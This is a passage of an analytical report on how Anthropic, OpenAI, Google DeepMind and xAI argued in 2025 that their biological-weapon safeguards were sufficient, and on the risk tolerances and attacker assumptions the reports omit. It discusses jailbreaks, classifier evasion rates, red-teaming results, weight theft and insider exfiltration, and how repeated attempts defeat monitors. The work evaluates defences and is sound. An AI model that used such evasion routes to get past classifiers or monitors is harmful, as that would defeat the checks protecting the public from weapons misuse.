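# Missing risk tolerances and attacker assumptions in the 2025 safeguard reports of frontier AI developers

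## What a safeguard report claims and what is needed to check it

In a safeguard report, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer argues that a model's protections are good enough to justify releasing it. In 2025, four developers of the most capable general-purpose models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) published such arguments about biological weapons. A model that helps a virologist work out why an experiment failed might also help someone with bad intentions and little training produce a pathogen. All four companies said their strongest models might be good enough at biology to pose this risk, and that their safeguards kept it low enough. Evaluators, researchers and watchdog groups objected that the public documents left out how much risk the company would accept, which attacker the safeguards had to withstand and how much risk remained.

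### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, or that the model is safe even if it has them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, makes this distinction and says that the companies made only the first argument until about May 2025.

The capability argument needs few assumptions about attackers. Testers put hard laboratory questions to a version of the model that does not refuse them, and if it answers badly enough, even a patient and clever attacker has nothing to extract. A safeguard argument applies to a model that may well have the dangerous knowledge, so it must show that people who want that knowledge can't get it out. Whether they can depends on who they are and how hard they try.

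The companies had written this sequence into their rules in advance. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a usual procedure with two stages. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards running) is acceptable. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company must also act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is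 sufficiently below it. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore be enough to require safeguards, and in 2025 the companies mostly reported this kind of uncertainty.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds for biology. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. OpenAI's "High" level covers meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's covers significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties. All three describe uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The baseline tools differ, so one model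 could show somewhat different uplift under each policy. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses the tools of 2023 as its baseline, OpenAI's framework uses those of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares with not using generative AI at all.

### The change between May and August 2025

Anthropic was the first developer to act. It had justified releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous leading model, on the grounds that the model's capabilities were sufficiently far below the CBRN threshold, but it no longer had that confidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the new model did clearly better on weapons-related proxy tasks and that outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic "could not rule out" that the model needed its stricter protections,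 known as ASL-3, so it activated them as a precaution. It reserved the right to remove them if further testing put the model below the threshold.

On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described how the company was adding safeguards as its models improved. Executives said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that they expected coming models to reach the High level. ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf, followed on 17 July and was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm, and that it too was taking a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August, when it described the reasoning version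 as "on the cusp" of the capability.

On 1 August, Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the company's CBRN threshold. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. xAI was the bluntest of the four developers, describing biology skills well above its human expert baselines and saying it had deployed filters because of them.

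Three of the four companies left open whether their models had dangerous capabilities and relied on safeguards in case they did. If Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent did have them, the safeguards were the main protection against a determined user; otherwise they were unnecessary. The companies stopped saying in summer 2025 that their best models lacked dangerous capabilities, but this is poor evidence of when models became dangerous. According to the AI Lab Watch post, the companies never properly showed that the preceding generation (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro) lacked such capabilities either. The safeguard argument was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI was treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

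### How the safeguards work

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use broadly the same one, in which making a biological weapon takes a long time, amateurs tend to fail at several steps, and an attacker who relies on a model has to query it repeatedly. Anthropic expects dozens of queries over weeks if not months.

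The safeguards aim to break up that long conversation. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals alone are too easy to get around, so they add classifiers, separate models that read prompts or answers and block those they judge dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field, because an attacker who has one can keep using it for a whole project. To find jailbreaks before attackers do, companies use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards, and then fix the weaknesses this exposes. They also use slower measures, including reviewing past conversations, banning accounts and paying outsiders who report jailbreaks.

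These safeguards depend on the company running the model on computers it controls. Anyone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the safeguards. A complete safeguard argument therefore has to cover theft as well as misuse of the product.

### What an outsider needs to test the claim

Each report makes a sufficiency claim, which says in varying words that the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI refers to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Anthropic to being robust to persistent attempts at misuse, Google DeepMind to mitigations that address the risks it has identified, and xAI to a model that presents a low risk. To test any of these claims, an outsider needs a risk tolerance, a set of attacker assumptions and an estimate of residual risk.

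A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer or regulator is prepared to accept, stated before anyone judges the evidence. A company that sets its tolerance after seeing its results can always choose one that its model meets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This defines the size of the harm, but a tolerance would also state how likely the harm may be, or how much likelier a model may make it, before the company holds back a release. A tolerance can also be stated without a number. For example, a company could promise to delay a model if hired amateurs, given a month and a modest budget, got usable instructions out of it. Outsiders could then check whether the company kept its promise.

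A developer may take responsibility only for marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to a baseline such as a world that already contains competitors' models. The AI Lab Watch post quotes clauses in which Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to lower their safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. A risk tolerance can depend on what competitors do, but readers need to know whether it does.

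Attacker assumptions are the skill, time, money, number of attempts and access that a developer assumes attackers will have. The labels "novice" and "low-resourced actor" partly specify these by indicating an attacker's knowledge of biology and budget, but not whether the same person is good at jailbreaking, can open fifty accounts or knows someone who sells working jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis is "sensitive to a series of assumptions" about attackers' motivations, resources and effort. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they withhold the details of their threat models to avoid assisting misuse. That is a good reason to omit details about pathogens and production steps, but a weaker reason to omit how many hours of attack a safeguard can withstand, and Anthropic did publish figures of that kind for an earlier system.

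Residual risk is the hardest part to estimate. Red-teaming shows how often a safeguard fails in a test. Estimating the risk also requires judging how many people will try to get past the safeguard, how many will succeed, how much the model's help would improve their chances of causing harm, and how bad the outcome would be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has shown how to combine these quantities into a figure for expected harm. Anthropic holds that nobody can yet ground such figures in real-world statistics. That may well be right, and it is a reason to give wide ranges and say plainly what is unknown. If a company says only that the risk is low enough, readers cannot tell how much risk it thinks remains. Safety engineers call the full argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google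 DeepMind says it wrote one for Deep Think, for internal use.

### Why the attacker matters

How much protection a safeguard gives depends heavily on the attacker, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 90% chance of being blocked, regardless of the results of other attempts. An attacker who needs one answer and has 20 tries fails only if all 20 are blocked. The probability of that is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the attacker gets the answer about 88% of the time.

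If someone's plan requires ten different answers and each try has a 10% chance of success, one try at each gives a one in ten billion chance (0.1^10) of getting all ten. With 20 tries at each, the chance is 27%.

| What the attacker needs | Safeguard stops 90% of attempts | Safeguard stops 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, 20 tries | 88% | 18% |
| Ten answers, one try at each | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 quintillion |
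| Ten answers, 20 tries at each | 27% | 1 in 25 million |
| Ten answers, 50 tries at each | 95% | 1 in 11,000 |

Even a leaky safeguard is useful against an attacker whose plan requires many answers, but enough repeated tries can undo that protection. Even a very high success rate therefore tells readers very little unless the report also describes the attacker. Dataconomy quotes Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI as saying in June 2025 that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient. On the assumptions above, a failure rate of one in 100,000 gives an attacker who needs a single answer an even chance after about 69,000 tries. Whether that is good enough depends on whether anyone could make that many tries before the company noticed.

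Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker's chances can be higher or lower than the independent calculation gives. Suppose one jailbreaking method in ten defeats the safeguard on every question and the other nine never work. The safeguard still stops 90% of attempts on average, but an attacker who picks a method at random and sticks to it has a one in ten chance of getting all ten answers, instead of one in ten billion. This is why universal jailbreaks matter so much. Now suppose instead that the safeguard always lets one question in ten through and always blocks the rest. Repeating a blocked question never helps, so an attacker who needs a single answer has a 10% chance of getting it in twenty tries, instead of 88%. Anthropic reports that the ease of jailbreaking varies with the question.

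Each refusal gives the attacker a hint about what to rephrase. Google DeepMind points out that every further attempt is also another chance for the company to notice. The company can then ban the user or repair the weakness, often within one to ten days by Anthropic's account. But a banned user may come back under another name, and OpenAI lists the use of multiple accounts among the weaknesses it expects attackers to exploit.

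A public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier set of classifiers gives some evidence of how far one success carries over to the next. Red-teamers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. After answering seven, they still needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the eighth. A working jailbreak evidently helped with the next question without solving it, so these attacks fall somewhere between independent attempts and a single jailbreak that works on every question. The participants had a grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. However, Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

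The arithmetic also counts every answer as either obtained or refused, although a jailbroken answer is often vaguer or less complete than the one an unguarded model would give. Two successful jailbreaks can therefore help an attacker to very different degrees. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

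## Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published two documents with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes the new measures, and the redacted *ASL-3 Deployment Safeguards Report* argues that they are good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect eight days before the release, required such an argument. Under this policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards meet the required standard. They share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about its policy. If the company can't show that the safeguards meet the standard, it must restrict the model. Those who wanted to release Claude Opus 4 therefore had the burden of proof, but it was less clear what they had to prove.

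### From "robust" to "significant obstacles"

The policy requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. It sets seven criteria for this, some of which specify required results. Red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to keep extracting information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must also make repairs quickly enough that the system as a whole doesn't meaningfully increase that ability.

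In the safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledges that the overall standard can reasonably be interpreted in several ways. It chose to interpret the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It says that when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that the commitment was meant to end this. It also argues that the policy provides for monitoring and quick repairs on the assumption that defences will sometimes fail. In its view, guarding against every conceivable path would bring more burden than benefit and take effort away from other safety work.

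Anthropic is right that a standard of perfection would be unreasonable, but a defence can be a significant obstacle and still fall far short of perfect. The company concludes that universal jailbreaks are now "significantly more difficult" to develop or obtain, but this only compares them with the easy jailbreaks of the past. Safeguards can improve greatly and may still be too weak for the harm they are meant to prevent. Readers can't tell whether "more difficult" amounts to the policy's "highly unlikely" without knowing how hard attackers will try.

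### The argument that the risk cannot be quantified

Anthropic says it used a largely qualitative standard, with no numerical target, because there are no solid real-world statistics for confidently estimating the probability of a catastrophe or the expected damage. According to the report, nobody has yet established empirically that AI can help individuals make and use these weapons, but the direction of the technology makes the risk worth taking seriously.

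The lack of a series of AI-assisted biological attacks to count mainly made it harder to estimate the risk. A company can set a risk tolerance without knowing the current risk, just as a regulator can require a dam to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year before any engineer has inspected it. Anthropic also had much of the data it needed to set a target for the safeguards, because it had measured how long people took to find jailbreaks, how much detail the jailbreaks recovered and how fast it could retrain a classifier.

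Anthropic did express probabilities in words, calling its main assumptions "highly likely" to capture most of the risk and describing several routes to harm as unlikely. Rough numerical ranges would have implied little more knowledge than these words do, and would have let outside experts see where they disagreed. A fair objection is that a figure based on guesswork can acquire an authority it doesn't deserve. A footnote in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the size of the risk, and even the company's ability to estimate it, as a matter of "healthy debate" inside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new policy that provides for reports that "quantify risk".

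The monitoring criterion in the policy in force in May 2025 required Anthropic to decide in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were keeping the danger within an "accepted risk range". The wording presupposes that such a range exists, and the lack of statistics doesn't excuse Anthropic from the requirement. An appendix to the safeguards report cites the section on ongoing assessment as the relevant evidence for this criterion. In that section, Anthropic lists what it will watch, including changes in the threat model, the public availability of universal jailbreaks, leaked credentials and black-market sales. If Anthropic learns of a meaningful change, the Responsible Scaling Officer will investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

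These are sensible things to watch, but Anthropic gives no level at which any of them would put the system outside the accepted range. It mentions stronger defences as a possible response to "excessive public exploits" without saying how many would be excessive, and it describes its possible responses as examples "rather than commitments". Anthropic partly explains this in a footnote to its policy. The red-teaming criterion has no pass mark, it writes, because a principled one would depend on how well the company can spot jailbreaks and how quickly it can respond. That is a good reason to leave a pass mark out of a general policy, but a weaker one for leaving it out of a report on specific safeguards that Anthropic had already built and tested.

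Anthropic is more open to criticism for not saying what result would count as failure than for not giving a number. A tolerance in words would have met the objection if it had described such a result. Anthropic could have promised to withdraw the model if a public universal jailbreak stayed open for more than two weeks, or if novices using a known jailbreak wrote clearly better weapons plans than novices with only the internet. It ran an experiment of the second kind but did not tie the release to the outcome. The phrase "significant obstacles" does not tell readers what would count as failure. Skilled attackers needed about 50 hours to defeat an earlier version of the classifiers, which Anthropic regards as substantial effort, but readers cannot tell whether it would also have accepted ten hours or two.

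A test without numbers can work. Anthropic's own rule on capabilities had none, and it required the stricter protections once the company couldn't rule out the danger. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the aim was to "bias towards caution".

### The attacker Anthropic described

The policy describes the attacker in more detail than the safeguards report does. Anthropic assumes attackers with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, have funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start. It expects them to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, based on consultations with the consulting firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a wider group of experts.

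Neither document says how much funding the attackers have, how many accounts they can open or how good they are at jailbreaking. Jailbreaking skill matters a lot because Anthropic expects attackers to rely mainly on jailbreaks others have published. Someone with a computer science degree fits the description of a person with basic technical training, and could be very good at getting past classifiers despite being hopeless at virology.

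Anthropic did not publish other parts of its threat model. Its policy requires "a compelling case" that the company has sufficiently mapped the ways an adversary could misuse the model, but the only public evidence for this criterion is a line in the appendix stating that the details are internal only. Anthropic also withheld its account of how the safeguards work on partners' computers. According to the policy, the company treats its list of specific weapons capabilities of concern as sensitive but plans to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The public can see which threats Anthropic prioritized but cannot check whether it missed any.

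The safeguards were also narrower than the threshold that triggered them, which covers all CBRN weapons. Anthropic states in a footnote that the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. According to its announcement, the measures do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

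Much of this depends on the assumption that attackers need help for weeks, and Anthropic admits that it isn't sure of this. A novice might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone over the following months. Anthropic "provisionally" left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that anyone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. Even if that is true, a short period of help could still be dangerous.

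Anthropic's own experiments give some reason to worry about even short periods without safeguards. In trials it described in September 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. A written plan is a long way from a weapon, and Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies, but they suggest that a model without safeguards can help considerably with planning in two days.

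### Seven ways to get the model's help

Under these assumptions, Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker might get help. It treats a publicly known universal jailbreak as the most important, because such jailbreaks already existed for most models that rely on refusals alone. It judges the other six unlikely.

| Route | Anthropic's reason for expecting it to be rare or unlikely |
|---|---|
| The attacker uses a public universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and the company can notice and repair them quickly |
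| The attacker finds a universal jailbreak alone | The attacker would have to find it well before everyone else who is looking |
| The attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else, for example on the black market | Only a few people could know of it, none of them could report it, and buying it risks detection |
| The attacker abuses a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and looks for leaked access keys |
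| The attacker steals the model's weights | Security controls make theft very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| Someone else steals the weights and spreads an unguarded copy | Theft is hard, and Anthropic would probably notice the copy and try to shut it down |
| The attacker asks harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this |

The case against private jailbreaks depends on bug hunters finding jailbreaks before attackers do. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks. It calculates that a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top rate. This should attract many honest searchers, but they won't necessarily find the same jailbreak as the attacker. Money may also tempt some finders not to report theirs, and Anthropic recognises that the bounty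 could lose its effect if universal jailbreaks were worth more than it pays.

The argument about harmless-looking questions has the least support of the seven, because it cites the purpose of the classifiers but no test of whether they achieve it. In the company's other results, the classifiers it was preparing to release blocked 72.3% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, and 64.6% of those in WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They blocked everything from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic didn't expect to block all of the two public sets, since these leave out the most dangerous questions. It is reasonable to let biologists ask about related subjects, but an attacker can ask about them too, and the report contains no experiment on how much the answers would help a novice.

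The chance that at least one route is open can also be substantial even if each is unlikely to be. Suppose that each of the six lesser routes had a one in twenty chance of being open to a particular attacker, independently of the others. The chance that at least one was open would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Anthropic may have had much smaller probabilities in mind, but "unlikely" could mean one in twenty or one in ten thousand.

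### What the tests measured

The best-known evidence comes from the public challenge on chemical weapons described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get forbidden answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, with feedback from an automated grader. Of the 339 people who passed the first of the eight questions, four went on to pass them all, on the sixth and seventh days. Each took at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

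The figure of 50 hours is most relevant to an attacker working alone. For public jailbreaks, a better measure is how long a whole community takes to find one, and here a crowd that spent roughly 3,700 hours in total needed less than a week. The crowd was helped by the grader's feedback (participants needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question) and by a fixed target, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. On the other hand, Anthropic later deployed smaller classifiers that it had tuned to raise fewer false alarms, which may also have made them easier to defeat. It isn't clear how these differences balance out.

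In an earlier test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding one jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as a success, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. His objection is weaker under Anthropic's threat model, because an attacker who needs dozens of answers gains little from a method that yields two, but this reasoning depends on the assumption that attackers need that many.

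Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the model less useful. It scored answers from the public challenge by counting specific details, such as a temperature or the name of a precursor chemical. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed the grader earned about 70% as many points as answers from an unguarded model. The company describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 points to 4.4. It notes that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so the contest rules probably explain some of the shortfall.

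Most of the published figures for the classifiers that Anthropic was about to release come from automated tests. In one test, the company reran attacks that had succeeded against an early version in the bug bounty. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the predecessor that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, which reduced the share getting through by about three quarters. In another test, Anthropic produced 10,000 examples by applying known jailbreaking methods to 25 harmful biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them.

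These results suggest that the new system was at least as strong as the old one against familiar attacks. They are weaker evidence of how well it resists people who study it and adapt. People who attacked it found several methods that extracted relevant information. In most cases the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's, but Anthropic says this varied. Anthropic had fixes for all the weaknesses. It doesn't report how many people took part or how long they spent.

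The evidence for quick repairs is better. Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half, had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deployment could add days. The main drawback was that false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of ordinary biology questions. Anthropic warns that some new attack methods will probably get around such repairs entirely.

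The experiment in the last appendix comes closest to testing whether a jailbreak helps a novice. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience, and asked them to spend up to 16 hours on a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search tools, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. People with biosecurity experience graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups, and the difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group was not statistically significant.

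This is good evidence that the jailbreak made the model much less useful, but not that the jailbreak gave no help. With eight people in a group, a trial can reliably detect only very large effects (about 1.5 standard deviations, on the usual assumptions), so this one could have missed a moderate advantage from the jailbreak. Technical problems also delayed the jailbreak group, which received an extra day to compensate. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and warns against assuming that they apply to other jailbreaks.

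Even so, Anthropic was doing more than its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, credits only Anthropic with a human trial on biological weapons. It cites a related trial from the model's system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes with each new model.

### A forecast of one day in five to ten

The safeguards report contains one numerical forecast of how the safeguards will perform in use. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It adds that these jailbreaks will probably weaken the model's answers somewhat. If they are available far more often than forecast, Anthropic thinks it will very likely notice and be able to consider costly remedies.

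The forecast deserves credit because it commits Anthropic to a claim that events could prove wrong. But outsiders would have trouble checking it, because they would need a record of when each jailbreak appeared and when Anthropic fixed it, and a rule for deciding which jailbreaks were "highly effective". Anthropic admits that it is often unclear which ones are.

One day in ten is about 36 days a year, and one day in five is 73. How much this helps an attacker depends on when those days occur and how many the attacker needs. Suppose an attacker has 60 days and needs access on at least 20 of them, and each day has the same independent chance of offering a working public jailbreak. The chance of getting 20 or more days of access is less than one in a million at one day in ten, and about 1% at one day in five. This attacker is therefore more than 10,000 times as likely to get enough access at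 the top of Anthropic's range as at the bottom.

Other assumptions make the safeguards look much weaker. Even if jailbreaks work on only one day in ten, an attacker who needs just one such day out of 60 is almost certain to get it, as is an attacker who needs 20 but has the full year that the policy allows. Real jailbreaks would probably last several days. If Anthropic took five days to fix each one, its forecast would imply between seven and fifteen a year at most. A patient attacker would have to learn each new method, work in bursts and avoid a ban, and the calculation does not account for these difficulties.

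To turn the forecast into an estimate of risk, Anthropic would have needed several more figures. For public jailbreaks, the calculation could take this form:

expected extra harm per year = N × a × u × H

Here N is the number of people who seriously try to make such a weapon in a year, and a is the share of them who get enough jailbroken help from the model. That help raises their chance of success by u, and H is the average harm if they succeed. The company would add a similar term for each of the other six routes.

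The forecast helps estimate only a, and Anthropic would also have to say how long each jailbreak lasts, how many attackers notice it and how many get caught. The trial with 24 people is relevant to u, but it measured the quality of written plans, and nobody knows how much a better score raises the chance of producing a weapon. N is probably the hardest to estimate from outside government. Honest ranges for all four would be wide, and their product might span several orders of magnitude. The calculation would still show which assumption mattered most and whether the conclusion held under a pessimistic estimate of it.

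*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits OpenAI, "and especially Anthropic", with a reasonable plan and decent evidence that the safeguards are fairly robust, but does not consider the result a full valid safety case. That seems right. Anthropic showed that its classifiers made jailbreaking much harder and that it could fix many weaknesses quickly, and it was candid about the limits of its tests. But it did not connect these results to a level of risk or say what level it would accept.

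### The dispute over insiders

Anthropic was more specific about who might steal the model. Its policy requires security that protects the weights against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and untargeted state-sponsored attacks. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

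The version that took effect on 14 May also narrowed the protection against employees. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, meaning anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

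The AI Lab Watch post calls the exclusion dubious. The exclusion probably covers many employees, and an outsider can often get in by hacking one of them, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The post also guesses, with some support from the timing, that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for a thief who keeps the model than for one who publishes it. The company can fix a jailbreak within days, but it cannot recall copies of a leaked model, and a single leak could give large numbers of people the unguarded access it fears. Although the standard excludes these insiders, Anthropic still has controls on them. It says an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for access that soon expires. The company was also starting to limit how fast data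 could leave its secure systems, which makes a large model harder to copy out. In its announcement, Anthropic promised further work against more sophisticated insiders.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order staff to extract the weights of Anthropic's models, because these companies run the models in their data centres and physically control the machines. Since the policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, he concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking it. He didn't think the underlying choice was especially reckless, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

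Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the May revision had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He thought it natural to count people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders, and doubted that those companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader meaning would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

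Anthropic had set out this part of its attacker assumptions more fully than any other, yet a careful reader and an Anthropic employee still disagreed about whom it covered. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point, and that the exchange had added to his doubts about putting so much specific detail in the policy. Habryka replied that the policy could be less specific and still be clearer about whom it excluded.

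## OpenAI's reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's internal rules already required most of what critics found missing from its public reports. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires the company to decide what each safeguard must achieve and assess the residual risk before it releases a model at the High level. OpenAI applied these rules to ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and summarised its reasoning in each system card.

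### What the framework requires

A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. In biology, OpenAI worries that terrorist attacks with known agents will become significantly more likely and more frequent. It does not say how much of that increase may remain once the safeguards are running.

The framework does set out a procedure for reaching a judgement. Staff identify the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. For every safeguard, they decide how to measure its efficacy and set an "efficacy threshold" it has to reach. They then write an internal Safeguards Report, which matches the routes to harm with the safeguards, details the safeguards' efficacy, assesses the residual risk and notes any limitations in the evidence.

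An appendix suggests that red-teamers record the resources they needed to succeed or how many accounts they opened undetected, and that the company time how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. Outsiders could learn a good deal from these figures about which attackers the safeguards can stop. But OpenAI presents them as illustrations and doesn't promise to use them.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Company leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership also makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk, and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

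OpenAI expects the group to recommend whatever is needed to keep residual risks "at acceptable levels", but does not define an acceptable level. In practice, the risk tolerance is whatever the chief executive accepts for a particular release. This makes it clear who is responsible, but outsiders cannot predict which models would exceed that tolerance.

### What OpenAI published about ChatGPT Agent

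Under the framework, the internal report should include thresholds and a risk assessment, but OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes. Leaving them out of a system card therefore doesn't violate the framework, though it limits what readers can check.

| What the framework asks for | What OpenAI published for ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|
| Routes to severe harm, each matched to safeguards | Two broad pathways and a list of weaknesses attackers might exploit, without a route-by-route match |
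| A way to measure each safeguard | Methods for testing the model's training and both classifiers, and a brief trial of account bans |
| An efficacy threshold for each safeguard | One figure: the first classifier must catch at least 95% of biology-related content |
| Details of how well the safeguards work | Scores for the training and both classifiers, and results from red-teaming |
| An assessment of residual risk | Five remaining risks described in words, with no figure or range |
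| Limitations of the evidence | A few, such as a warning that a study of novices was an imperfect proxy for real conditions |

The one published threshold applies to the fast classifier that first checks whether a conversation is about biology. The threshold is a minimum recall of 95%, where recall is the share of biology-related content that the classifier catches. In testing it caught 96%. If the classifier flags a conversation, a slower model that OpenAI calls the reasoning monitor decides whether the user may see the answer.

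OpenAI measured this on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, where most people who ask about biology have no reason to hide it. An attacker might well disguise the subject, and content that the first classifier misses never reaches the monitor. The threshold is a sensible engineering target, but it doesn't measure how often a determined person would get through. OpenAI published no equivalent minimum for the speed of its bans or for the monitor, which makes the harder decision.

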